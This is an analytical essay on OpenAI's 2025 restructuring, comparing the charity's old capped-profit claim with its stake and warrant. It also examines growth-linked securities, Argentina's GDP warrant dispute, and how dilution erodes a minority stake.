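OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to finance its research. It announced that it would agree a cap on returns with each investor in advance, that the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that anything beyond the caps would go to the charity. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore collect up to $1 billion.

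Later investors negotiated their own caps. Microsoft, which also invested in 2019, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019), so its maximum return cannot be inferred from the 100-times limit. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects what little became public after that. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the cap was in "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investments. Press reports in 2023 said the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared.

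Financially, the charity was like a shareholder in a company with an enormous loan to repay. Investors would receive profits first, up to their caps, and the charity would get whatever was left. Its claim would be worth nothing if OpenAI did moderately well, but nearly as much as the whole company if OpenAI did spectacularly well. The charity reportedly also had an ordinary stake of about 2%.

This claim was stronger than a Windfall Clause in one respect, because the charity controlled the company that would owe it the money. The 2019 rules also allowed only directors without a financial stake to vote on payouts to investors when those payouts might conflict with the charity's mission. But the charity's own board could still agree to give up the claim, and in 2025 it did so unanimously.

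### A stake and a warrant

The restructuring removed the caps and turned everyone's interest into ordinary shares that gain and lose value together. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% at the time, Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. The Foundation also kept the power to appoint the company's board, through special shares called Class N stock.

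The warrant lasts 15 years and gives the Foundation shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold by the end. The higher the price is above that threshold, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI has not published the number of shares or the exact threshold price. Its public description also does not cover what would happen to the warrant if someone bought the company, or a government seized it, before 2040.

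A company that sells shares to the public normally has to describe large outstanding rights to its shares in a prospectus. OpenAI has applied for a stock market listing, but CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in June 2026 that the filing was confidential. By December, OpenAI had delayed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

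The Foundation's tax filing valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This included $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. If the rights are the warrant, as seems likely, the filing values the warrant at $26.8 billion.

That price allows a rough estimate of the warrant's size. The standard formula for valuing options depends heavily on volatility, which measures how much a share price moves from year to year. At 60% volatility and a 4% interest rate, the right to buy one share in 2040 at ten times the October 2025 price is worth about half a share today. A warrant worth $26.8 billion would then cover about 10% of OpenAI's shares. At 40% volatility it would cover nearly a quarter, and at 80% about 7%. The Foundation's accountants may have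 used another method, so 10% is only a reasonable working figure.

### What each claim would pay

The table below compares the old claim with the new one if OpenAI is worth $0.5 trillion, $5 trillion or $50 trillion in 2040. It relies on several assumptions:

- OpenAI pays out its whole value in 2040 and nothing before, and nobody pays tax.
- The old caps add up to $272 billion. This is an estimate by Matt Levine, a financial columnist, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites and considers too low.
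- In the column with rising caps, that total grows by 20% a year for 15 years, compounding, and reaches $4.19 trillion.
- OpenAI issues no new shares after October 2025, except under the warrant. Its share price therefore rises tenfold when its value reaches $5 trillion.
- The warrant covers new shares equal to 10% of the existing ones, at ten times the October 2025 price. The last column subtracts what the Foundation would pay for them.
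- The charity's old 2% stake is small enough to ignore.

| OpenAI's value in 2040 | Old claim, fixed caps | Old claim, rising caps | 26% stake | 26% stake and warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0.23 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion | $0.13 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $0.81 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $49.7 trillion | $45.8 trillion | $13 trillion | $16 trillion |

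With fixed caps, the old claim is better in every row. It overtakes the 26% stake once the company is worth more than $368 billion, and OpenAI was already worth more than that when the charity gave the claim up. With rising caps, the old claim would overtake the stake in 2040 only if the company were worth about $5.7 trillion, or had grown by about 18% a year from its 2025 value. A cap that rises by 20% a year grows like a debt with 20% interest, and few companies grow faster than that for long.

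The total of the caps matters as much as their growth. OpenAI raised a lot of money after Levine made his estimate, and each new investment came with its own cap. For every extra trillion dollars of caps, OpenAI would have to be worth about $1.35 trillion more before the old claim became more valuable than the stake.

At $50 trillion, the old claim is worth far more under either assumption, and the warrant makes up little of the difference. Even a warrant for an unlimited number of shares wouldn't fully match the old claim with fixed caps. The other shareholders, who own 74% of the company, would keep $3.7 trillion, the value of their shares at the threshold price, and the Foundation would get the remaining $46.3 trillion. An unlimited warrant would have been a new cap on the other shareholders' profits, set at ten times the 2025 value, and a 10% warrant is a weak version of that cap.

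The threshold also depends on the share price rather than the company's value. If OpenAI increased its number of shares by 50% by issuing new ones to investors, it would have to be worth $7.5 trillion, not $5 trillion, before the warrant paid anything.

Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the original plan, raises a different worry about the warrant in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The warrant pays only if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years, which gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution might serve the public better. This concern is reasonable because the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. However, the old claim had the same problem to a greater degree, since almost all of its value came from futures in which OpenAI earned trillions. An ordinary 26% stake probably gives the Foundation less reason to gamble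 than either the warrant or the old claim.

### The case that the charity was underpaid

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks the charity lost more than $250 billion in the exchange, and plausibly more than $500 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes an earlier post in which he argued that a fair price would have left the charity with over half of the company. His lower estimate fits that view if OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, the valuation he mentions for a stock-market listing. The charity's 26% stake would then be worth $260 billion, and another $250 billion would bring the stake to 51%.

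His main argument is that most of the money OpenAI might ever make depends on extreme success, and so lies above the caps. The charity therefore gave up more than the company's current value suggests, and the loss grows with the uncertainty about OpenAI's future. Suppose that in 2025 OpenAI had an even chance of ending up worth $1 trillion or nothing, an average of $500 billion. With fixed caps, the old claim would pay $728 billion or nothing, an average of $364 billion, while the 26% stake would average $130 billion.

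Under the rising caps, though, the old claim would get nothing from the same bet if it took until 2040 to pay off. Mowshowitz's figures therefore depend on the caps staying fairly low. Not For Private Gain says that a full assessment is impossible without the details of both the caps and the warrant, but thinks the new package is unlikely to match the expected value of the old one. If it doesn't, the group considers the exchange a loss for the public, to whom OpenAI had promised the money.

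Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose* recounts that in early 2025 Elon Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI and was suing to stop the restructuring, made an unsolicited bid of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit arm. That was about 29% of the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money that January. The bid would also have bought control of the company, whereas the Foundation received 26% and kept its power over the board. By this measure the final price doesn't look absurd. But a single hostile bidder offers what he thinks will win rather than what the asset is worth to the charity. The bid shows, at most, that Musk valued the claim at $97.4 billion or more.

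The charity got a much better deal than OpenAI first proposed. In January 2025 the press reported a stake worth about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain puts at 9% to 19% of the company. The original plan would also have ended the charity's control. By September, Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, was promising a stake of more than $100 billion in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025). Mowshowitz objects to calling this a victory, comparing it to talking a mugger down from taking all of your money to taking half.

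### The case for the deal

OpenAI defends the exchange partly on timing. Taylor (2025) writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that it gives the charity a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The old claim paid nothing until investors had reached their caps, and until then the charity had little money. Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*, a summary of the charity's tax data, lists total assets of $14.7 million in 2024. The Foundation has since announced a $25 billion programme for curing diseases and for technical work to make society resilient to AI.

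A charity that holds shares in a private company still has to sell some of them or borrow against them to fund work before advanced AI arrives, and each sale reduces its part of a later windfall. The Foundation made grants of about $41 million in 2025, roughly one dollar for every $4,000 of OpenAI shares and share rights it held at the end of the year. It had owned the shares for only two months by then, so this is weak evidence of how quickly it will spend in future.

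OpenAI also argues that the new structure makes it easier to raise money and hire staff, which could make a smaller percentage of the company worth more. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* illustrates this with an invented example. If OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the charity's control but could be worth $100 billion without it, a buyer can offer the charity 40% of the company in exchange for control. The charity swaps an asset worth $30 billion for one worth $40 billion, and the buyer gains too.

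This argument holds for the real exchange only if OpenAI's value rose a lot. With OpenAI worth $500 billion and fixed caps of $272 billion, the charity's old claim would have been worth $228 billion, even without counting the chance of extreme success. For a 26% stake to be worth as much, the company would have to be worth $877 billion. Investors valued it at $852 billion by June 2026, but that figure includes cash they had put in since the restructuring, and enthusiasm for AI might have raised OpenAI's value under the old structure too.

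Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have refused to buy capped shares, but says OpenAI could have sold them uncapped shares and left the existing caps in place. Removing the caps on existing investments raised no new money and gave those investors most of the upside that the charity lost. He also doubts that OpenAI risked having to repay investors who had bought in at valuations below $200 billion, because hardly any of them would want a refund once the company was worth $500 billion.

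This is the strongest point against the price, but it leaves out the investors' bargaining power. Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring, and its 2019 agreement limited OpenAI's ability to raise capital. Microsoft gave up that limit as part of a deal that brought it a stake worth about $135 billion. So the charity probably had to give Microsoft something in return for its consent. It is much less clear why the charity also had to release every other early investor from a cap they had knowingly accepted.

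The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, let the exchange go ahead after securing conditions on safety and governance. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune that the concessions ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". Neither office endorsed the price. Delaware issued a statement of no objection. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the California agreement, OpenAI's board declared the exchange fair, and the attorney general relied on what OpenAI had told him. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the Foundation's board. If their valuation took the caps into account, publishing it could settle much of the dispute.

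### How much safer the shares would have to be

A charity might reasonably accept less than its claim was worth on paper if it doubted that it would ever collect. In the table, at $5 trillion and with fixed caps, the 26% stake pays 27% as much as the old claim, so the exchange was worthwhile if the charity was less than 27% as likely to collect on the old claim as on the shares. That threshold is 32% at $50 trillion with the assumed warrant, and 57% at $0.5 trillion.

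There were good reasons to doubt that the charity would ever collect on its old claim in full. If press reports are right, OpenAI had agreed to raise the caps years before anyone reached most of them, which had already moved a large part of the charity's claim to investors. Mowshowitz argues that strong forces keep working to take away any "unnatural" control or profit interest, and a right to almost all the profits of one of the world's most valuable companies seems a clear example. By his own reasoning, the old claim deserved a large discount. But he also expects the warrant to go unhonoured and thinks the Foundation will be lucky to keep most of its shares.

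But discounting the charity's old claim because the promises behind it might be broken is a questionable way to set a fair price. The threat to the claim came mainly from OpenAI's managers and investors, and the investors gained most when the claim was removed. All but one of the directors who approved the exchange for the charity also sat on the new company's board. The caps would have been worth much more if the charity's board had been willing to insist on them.

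## Securities that pay only if AI causes explosive growth

OpenAI's charity lost its claim on profits above the caps because its own board agreed to give it up. A company would find it harder to cancel a claim that thousands of investors had bought and could resell. An outcome-contingent security can be such a claim. It has an owner from the day the issuer creates it, but it pays only if a defined event happens, such as explosive economic growth. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant is one example, though it is tied to a share price instead of growth. Such a security is property, like a share, and costs the issuer little in most futures, like a Windfall Clause, but someone still has to fund the payout if the event happens.

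### Paying the windfall in shares

O'Keefe and colleagues saw that the Windfall Clause could make fundraising harder, because investors choosing between two AI companies may prefer the one that hasn't promised away part of its windfall. They therefore considered a version in which a signatory could pay in non-voting shares instead of cash, using stock options or contingent convertible bonds.

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a charity gets options to buy 100 million shares at the current price of $100. If a windfall lifts the price to $1,000, the charity gains $900 per share, or $90 billion. A contingent convertible bond is a loan that turns into shares when a stated condition is met. The company might give the charity a $10 million bond that converts into 10% of the company's shares once its annual profits pass 1% of world output. The charity would be a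 creditor until the bond converted, when it would become a shareholder to whom the directors owe duties.

Paying the charity in shares helps with fundraising because the company can sell new investors preferred shares, which are paid before the charity's shares when the company distributes windfall profits. This could cost the charity a lot. If the company pays out $6 trillion and the new investors have first claim on $5 trillion, the charity's 10% share of the rest is $100 billion, instead of $600 billion. The charity could ask for a limit on preferred shares, but that would bring back part of the fundraising problem.

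O'Keefe favours a tradable security because he thinks it would probably make enforcement easier. He did not list his reasons, but several are plausible. Funds that specialise in suing debtors could buy the claims and pay for the lawsuit, which partly answers Leike's worry about companies outspending everyone else. The market price just before a breach would give a judge some evidence of what the holders had lost. And a company that wanted to change the terms would usually have to persuade many holders instead of one friendly charity. However, if a charity sells its claim, any later windfall goes to the buyer.

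Companies already use something similar in mergers. A contingent value right entitles the former shareholders of a purchased company to extra money if a specified event occurs, such as regulators approving a drug by a certain date. Such a right could have helped the charity whose founder's company sold its AI for $1 billion in cash, because the buyer would have owed the charity more if the AI later earned a windfall. But the buyer would also have controlled the AI and the accounts, so it could have delayed or relabelled the profits. A trigger based on growth in world output is harder to manipulate because no company controls world output.

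### A growth note, term by term

A security tied to world growth can also pay regardless of whose AI causes the boom, which protects a charity against a winner whose shares it doesn't own. A hypothetical "growth note" might have these terms:

| Term | Growth note |
|---|---|
| Issuer | An AI company, which gives the note to a charity |
| Trigger | World output, adjusted for inflation, at least 30% above its highest previous yearly level |
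| Payment | 0.001% of world output in the year of the trigger |
| Measurement | World Bank estimates, with an independent panel for disputes |
| Maturity | End of 2045 |
| Collateral | $450 million of shares in AI companies, held by an independent trustee |

If world output rose from $120 trillion to $156 trillion next year, the charity would receive $1.56 billion. Because the payment is a percentage of output, it would keep up with the economy as everyone else got richer, unlike a fixed sum.

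*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) is the source of the 30% threshold. It uses annual growth above that rate to define transformative AI that doesn't go wrong. The note doesn't require proof that AI caused the growth, because hardly anything else could and the issuer could dispute the proof in court. The comparison with the highest previous level of output matters more. If a disaster cut world output by a quarter and the economy then recovered, output would grow by 33% in the recovery, but nobody would be richer than before the disaster.

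People have already bet on such terms. *Explosive Growth Bet* (Bet On It) describes a wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Sanders loses if, before 2043, either world output or world energy use exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. He would then owe Barnett the value, at that time, of an index-fund holding that cost $4,000 in July 2023, so the prize rises with the stock market.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a larger bet, agreed that August. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level recorded a year or more earlier. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics later include AI systems. If the first estimate falls between 14.5% and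 15.5%, the parties wait for the third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. A growth note needs similar rules, because otherwise a small statistical revision could create or cancel a billion-dollar debt.

The trigger's main weakness is that a company can earn a windfall without explosive economic growth. A company could make $6 trillion a year, 5% of world output, while the world economy grew by only 5%. The growth note would then pay nothing, while a Windfall Clause would pay almost $1 trillion. The note is therefore useful alongside a claim on profits but a poor substitute for one.

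### Argentina's dispute over growth

Argentina issued growth-linked securities in 2005 and 2010, when it restructured about $94 billion of debt and its creditors lost roughly 75%. Some creditors thought the government's growth forecasts were too pessimistic, so it added a claim on future growth to make the offer more attractive. The Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024) shows that much can go wrong even when a trigger is carefully drafted.

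The securities, often called GDP warrants, run until 2035. They pay for a given year only if Argentina's output is above the level listed in the contract for that year and has grown faster than the listed level, which rises by 3% a year from 2015. Total payments cannot exceed 48% of the securities' face value.

Argentina's own statistics agency measures the output. Statisticians have to update their prices and methods every few years, and in 2014 the agency moved from 1993 prices to 2004 prices. The wider scope of the new method alone raised measured output by about 27%. The new method also changed growth rates, lowering the figure for 2008 from 6.76% to 3.10%. The court remarked that "true" GDP does not exist as a real-world concept.

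The contract had a provision for such changes. The listed output for each year was to be multiplied by the ratio of that year's actual output in the new prices to its actual output in 1993 prices. Taken literally, this gives the same result as testing everything in 1993 prices, because converting actual output to the new prices multiplies it by the same ratio. Argentina's lawyers objected that payments would then depend on an "obsolete 1993 measure of GDP" until 2035, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina warns of debt woes if US$1.5-billion award not reversed*.

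Argentina said it owed nothing for 2013. Four investors sued in London, and in 2023 a judge ordered it to pay about €1.3 billion. The Court of Appeal upheld the order in June 2024. This supports O'Keefe's view that tradable claims are easier to enforce. By one estimate, small investors made up more than 40% of the holders of Argentina's debt. Few of them could have paid for such a case, but the order covered the payments due to all holders.

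The growth note avoids one of Argentina's problems because the issuer doesn't measure the output. But the World Bank relies heavily on national statistics, so a change of method in a large country could affect the result. If the whole world broadened what it counts as output as much as Argentina did, measured growth would come close to the 30% trigger without any real growth. The note should therefore compare both years using the same method. Even then, AI could make growth much harder to measure. If an AI system provides nearly free medical advice that once cost hundreds of dollars, measured growth depends heavily on how statisticians value that advice.

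### What a payment in a boom is worth today

The price of a growth note depends on both the chance of payment and how much people would value the money when it arrived. An extra dollar usually matters less to people who are richer. Suppose that the trigger has a 20% chance of being met, and that everyone would then consume ten times as much as today. In a simple standard model, an extra dollar would then be worth a tenth as much to them. Ignoring ordinary interest, a note promising $1 billion would sell for about $20 million, although its expected payment is $200 million. An investor who divided the note's price by that of a safe bond promising the same amount, and treated the result as a probability, would put the chance of explosive growth at only 2.4%.

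Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that a payment would be worth nothing to its owner after human extinction, and perhaps also in an economy where everyone can already have whatever they want. They also show that the ratio between the prices of two claims due at the same time depends only on futures in which money still matters. If the issuer also sold an ordinary bond with the same payment date, investors could use the ratio of the two prices to exclude futures in which money is worthless. They would still have to estimate how much less money would matter in the remaining futures.

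Growth should also raise interest rates, which reduce the present value of later payments. Chow and colleagues start from a formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is consumption growth, and *σ* is people's willingness to shift consumption between years. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. That increase in the interest rate reduces the present value of $100 due in ten years from $82 to less than $7. A growth note should therefore pay in full as soon as the trigger is met.

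Chow and colleagues find that a higher risk of extinction would also raise interest rates, since people who may not survive have less reason to save. But they describe cases in which growth would not raise rates. If people care mainly about having more than others, or if new products keep giving them things worth buying, an extra dollar stays worth as much to them as they get richer.

Evidence from bond markets is hard to reconcile with the simple formula. Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released AI models. Long-term US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Yields may have fallen because investors expect less growth or a smaller risk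 of disaster, because AI profits are going to wealthy people who save more, or because those profits make government debt safer.

Economic models also give conflicting predictions. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that interest rates would rise substantially even before transformative AI arrived. A year later he built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, as Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises. A seller of growth notes could justify very different prices by choosing between these models.

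The value of such a security depends largely on who gets the gains. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents largely wrote from Chen's outline, models a boom in which total consumption rises by 50% but a typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Under the paper's assumption about how much people dislike losses, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. A 20% chance of $1 billion would be worth about $630 million to such households, compared with $20 million to the investors who became ten times richer. A charity that plans to help displaced workers should probably keep its growth note, since wealthy investors would pay far less for it than it is worth to those workers.

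Governments could make similar arrangements by law. Chen suggests designing transfers now that would begin only after an AI-driven boom. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* proposes a tax on company shares that starts when an index of job disruption reaches a crisis level. That index tracks harm to workers more closely than world growth does. But nobody owns a right to the revenue, so a later legislature could repeal the tax before it started.

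### An issuer that fails when the payment falls due

The issuer of a growth note may default in a boom, if a rival's AI has caused the boom and ruined the issuer, whereas a company with ordinary debt is most likely to default when business is bad. Suppose the issuer has a 40% chance of being the winner when the trigger is met. If it pays in full when it wins and a tenth of the debt when it loses, the charity will receive, on average, 46% of what the note promises. The issuer's ordinary credit rating would be little help in predicting this shortfall, because it mostly reflects futures without a boom.

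A government seems like a better issuer because its tax revenue should rise with growth, but it can also delay payment. Argentina's debt for 2013 was still in dispute in 2024, when economists expected its economy to shrink by 3.5%. Delay would be worse in an AI boom. If the world economy grew by 30% a year, it would be about 30 times larger after 13 years, and a fixed debt paid then would be a thirtieth as large relative to the economy.

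Collateral, property that the holder can take if the issuer doesn't pay, helps with default and delay. Its value in a boom depends on what the trustee holds. The table below shows what $450 million of collateral might be worth when the growth note's trigger is met. As in the earlier comparison of assets, it assumes that a winning AI company's shares rise tenfold and a losing company's shares fall by 80%. It also assumes that interest rates are 31% and that the bonds have ten years left and pay 4% a year.

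| Collateral | Issuer wins | Rival wins | Outsider wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer's own shares | $4,500 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| Equal amounts of shares in the issuer and two rivals | $1,560 million | $1,560 million | $90 million |
| Ten-year government bonds | $84 million | $84 million | $84 million |
| Short-term government debt | $450 million | $450 million | $450 million |

The issuer's own shares are nearly worthless when the charity needs them most. The mixed shares cover the whole $1.56 billion if the issuer or either of the two rivals wins, but not if an outsider wins. Long-term bonds, which lenders usually regard as safe collateral, are the worst choice in a boom.

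The Argentine case gives some evidence that collateral works, but only up to its value. Argentina had to pay €330 million into court before it could appeal, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds EUR 1.3 billion judgment* (2024). The news aggregator Particle News reports that the holders have collected only about €300 million posted as security, out of a debt that has grown to about €1.6 billion with interest. Funds have also claimed about €1.6 billion more for 2017, 2021 and 2022. *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (Maza, 2026) reported that the government still faced both the judgment and the new claims in June 2026.

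Full cash collateral would remove most of the default risk, but the note would no longer be cheap. If the company borrows at 8% and earns 4% on $1.56 billion of short-term government debt, it loses about $62 million a year. Those losses would total roughly $1.2 billion by the end of 2045, even if the payment never fell due. A company willing to spend that much might do better to give the charity shares.

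A growth note could be funded more cheaply if it worked like a catastrophe bond, which insurers use to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors in a catastrophe bond hand over their money at the start, earn extra interest, and lose some or all of the money if the disaster happens. People who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth could invest in the growth note. The AI company would pay their extra interest, and the charity would get their money if the trigger were met, even if the company had gone bankrupt by then.

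The August 2026 bet gives a rough idea of the price. Its odds imply a 20% chance that American growth reaches 15% by the end of 2033, or about a 3% chance each year. At those odds, $1 billion of cover might cost the company $30 million a year. It could cost less, because investors who expect to be rich in a boom won't much mind losing money in one. But matching the $970.8 billion that a Windfall Clause could pay in a single year would require sceptics to lock up almost a trillion dollars. The method is therefore much better suited to emergency relief than to sharing the windfall.

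## How new share issues shrink a minority stake

A charity that wants a large part of a windfall will usually do better with shares than with a growth note. But AI companies keep issuing shares to pay for computing power, which dilutes existing holders' stakes. The earlier comparison of promises and stakes assumed that dilution would leave the recipient with 60% of its original percentage ownership. Whether that is realistic depends on how much money the company raises and at what share price.

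### The arithmetic of a funding round

Suppose a company has *N* shares and a charity owns a fraction *s* of them. Investors put in new money, *M*, at a price of *p* per share, so the company issues *M*/*p* new shares. The charity still has *sN* shares, but the total is now *N* + *M*/*p*. Its new stake is therefore:

*sN* / (*N* + *M*/*p*) = *s* × *pN* / (*pN* + *M*)

Here *pN* is the company's value before the round, and *pN* + *M* is its value after the round, *V*. Since *pN* equals *V* − *M*, the formula becomes:

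new stake = old stake × (1 − *M*/*V*)

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. The new shares make up 14.3% of the company, so a holder with 26% who buys none of them falls to about 22.3%.

Dilution from later rounds compounds in the same way. Five rounds that each dilute existing holders by 10% reduce a 26% stake to about 15.4%, which is 59% of its original size and close to the 60% in the earlier comparison. The March round diluted holders by more than any one of these five would. However, OpenAI's next round diluted them much less. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described its first stage in November, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that the total had reached $15 billion within a week. If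 the valuation includes the new money, that round reduced existing holders' stakes by only 1.2%.

### What the OpenAI Foundation still owns

No public filing appears to give the Foundation's percentage after the March round. The New York Times obtained the Foundation's latest tax filing, but its report still used the 26% figure that OpenAI gave in October 2025, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). An unofficial ownership table from April, *The $852B Cap Table Mess* (2026), lists the Foundation at 25.8%, well above the 22.3% that the formula gives.

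Money that investors had promised but not yet paid could explain only part of the difference. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that $35 billion of its $50 billion is not due until OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) schedules its $30 billion in equal instalments in April, July and October. Without Amazon's conditional money and SoftBank's last two instalments, OpenAI could have received at most $67 billion of the round by April. The Foundation would then have had 23.8%, which closes less than half of the gap. The unofficial table also gives Amazon 5.88%, almost exactly what $50 billion buys at a valuation of $852 billion, so it already includes Amazon's conditional money. That money therefore can't explain the table's high figure for the Foundation.

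Microsoft's accounts are better evidence. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI on 31 March, according to a commentary on bubbles.town, and about 25% on 30 June, according to its annual report, Microsoft (2026). The unofficial table has 26.79%. The total Microsoft had paid in rose only from $11.8 billion to $11.9 billion in those three months, so it bought few new shares. If the Foundation's stake shrank in the same proportion, it was about 24% at the end of June, though it could have been anywhere from roughly 23% to 25% because Microsoft rounds its percentages.

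The table could still be right if a contract protected the Foundation from dilution, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced one. Without one, the Foundation's stake should fall to about 22% once Amazon has paid in full.

### When a smaller percentage is worth more

The March round reduced existing holders' percentage stakes but not their value, as any sale of new shares at a fair price should. A 26% stake in a company worth $730 billion before the round became 22.3% of one worth $852 billion afterwards, and was worth $190 billion both times. At November's valuation, a 22% stake would be worth $275 billion, more than twice the value of the Foundation's 26% in October 2025.

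Microsoft's stake has shrunk for longer. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft owned 32.5% of OpenAI before the funding rounds of 2025. Yet in the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion on its OpenAI investments, mainly because its smaller share of the restructured company was worth more in its accounts.

For a charity that hopes to share a windfall, though, the percentage it holds matters more than the stake's current value. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion in one year, a 26% holder would receive $260 billion and a 15.4% holder $154 billion. The second holder is worse off only if OpenAI would have earned the same windfall without the extra money from new shares. To make up for a 10% dilution, a funding round has to raise the expected windfall by 11%, for example by raising the company's chance of winning from 40% to 44.4%. Five such rounds have to raise it by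 69% in total, for example by raising that chance from 20% to 34%.

A company that would otherwise run out of computing power could easily pass this test. Passing is harder if all the leading companies raise money just to keep up with one another, because each dilutes its holders by 10% and none improves its chance of winning. A charity with shares in every company would then receive less no matter which company won, unless the extra spending also made the windfall larger.

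Dilution causes existing shareholders an immediate loss when a company sells new shares to someone else for less than they are worth. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $100 each, and a charity owns 10 million of them. The company sells 25 million new shares to a friendly investor at $40, raising $1 billion. It is now worth $11 billion, or $88 per share. The charity's holding has fallen from $1 billion to $880 million, while the investor has paid $1 billion for shares worth $2.2 billion. If the company had sold the new shares at $100, the charity's stake would still have shrunk from 10% to 8%, but its holding would have remained worth $1 billion.

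Insiders at an AI company have unusual opportunities to sell new shares for less than they are worth, because they may know that a new model is far better than investors think. Selling at last year's valuation could then look fair even though the buyer gets a bargain.

A buyer can also get a bargain by fixing the price early. Amazon may buy its remaining $35 billion of OpenAI shares at the March price at any time until the end of 2028. Judging by the valuations, OpenAI's share price rose by roughly half between March and November, so Amazon could get shares worth about $52 billion. Other shareholders would bear the difference of about $17 billion, including about $4 billion for the Foundation. In return, Amazon took on some risk, since it would normally have to buy at the March price even if OpenAI listed at a lower one. But if OpenAI neither lists nor meets the milestones in time, Amazon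 doesn't have to buy.

### Quieter routes

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which saves on salaries but dilutes other holders without bringing in cash. Issuing 3% of the company to staff every year would reduce a 26% stake to 19.2% after ten years. New investors often insist that the company set aside shares for future staff before they invest, so that only the earlier holders are diluted. Staff who sell their existing shares don't dilute anyone. OpenAI's employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, according to *The $852B Cap Table Mess*, which left the Foundation's percentage unchanged.

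Preferred shares can reduce what a stake pays without changing its percentage. SoftBank and Amazon both agreed to buy preferred shares in the March round. If the company is sold, holders of these shares can typically take their money back first, or convert to ordinary shares if that pays more. Suppose all the March investors have this right, nobody else does, and OpenAI is sold for $300 billion. The March investors would take back their $122 billion, and the Foundation would get 26% of the remaining $178 billion, or about $46 billion. If everyone were paid in proportion to their shares, it would get $67 billion.

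Above $852 billion, the March investors would gain more by converting their shares, and their priority would take nothing from the Foundation. Ordinary preferred shares are therefore a danger mainly when AI disappoints, unlike the special shares O'Keefe and colleagues considered, which would have first claim on a windfall. SoftBank's shares also convert automatically when OpenAI goes public. OpenAI hasn't published its full order of payment, but Microsoft says in its annual report that its liquidation rights differ from its ownership percentage.

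A company can also dilute its shareholders by moving its AI into a wholly owned subsidiary, which Delaware law allows without a shareholder vote, and then having the subsidiary sell new shares to investors. If the investors end up with 40% of the subsidiary, a charity that owns 10% of the parent has an indirect stake of only 6% in the AI. A contract that protects only the charity's percentage of the parent would not help, because that percentage is still 10%.

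The loss is more direct if the controlling shareholder owns the other company. Suppose the parent licenses a $5 billion model to that company for $1 billion. The charity's 10% stake loses $400 million in value, even though the parent has issued no shares. A charity should therefore ask for protection that covers subsidiaries, licences and deals with affiliates.

A forced buyout, or squeeze-out, reduces the stake to zero. The majority shareholder sets up a new company and merges the AI company into it, paying the other shareholders cash for their shares. In Delaware, holders of a majority of the votes can normally approve such a merger, and a shareholder with 90% can merge the companies without a vote. Minority shareholders who think the price is too low can ask a court to set a fair value.

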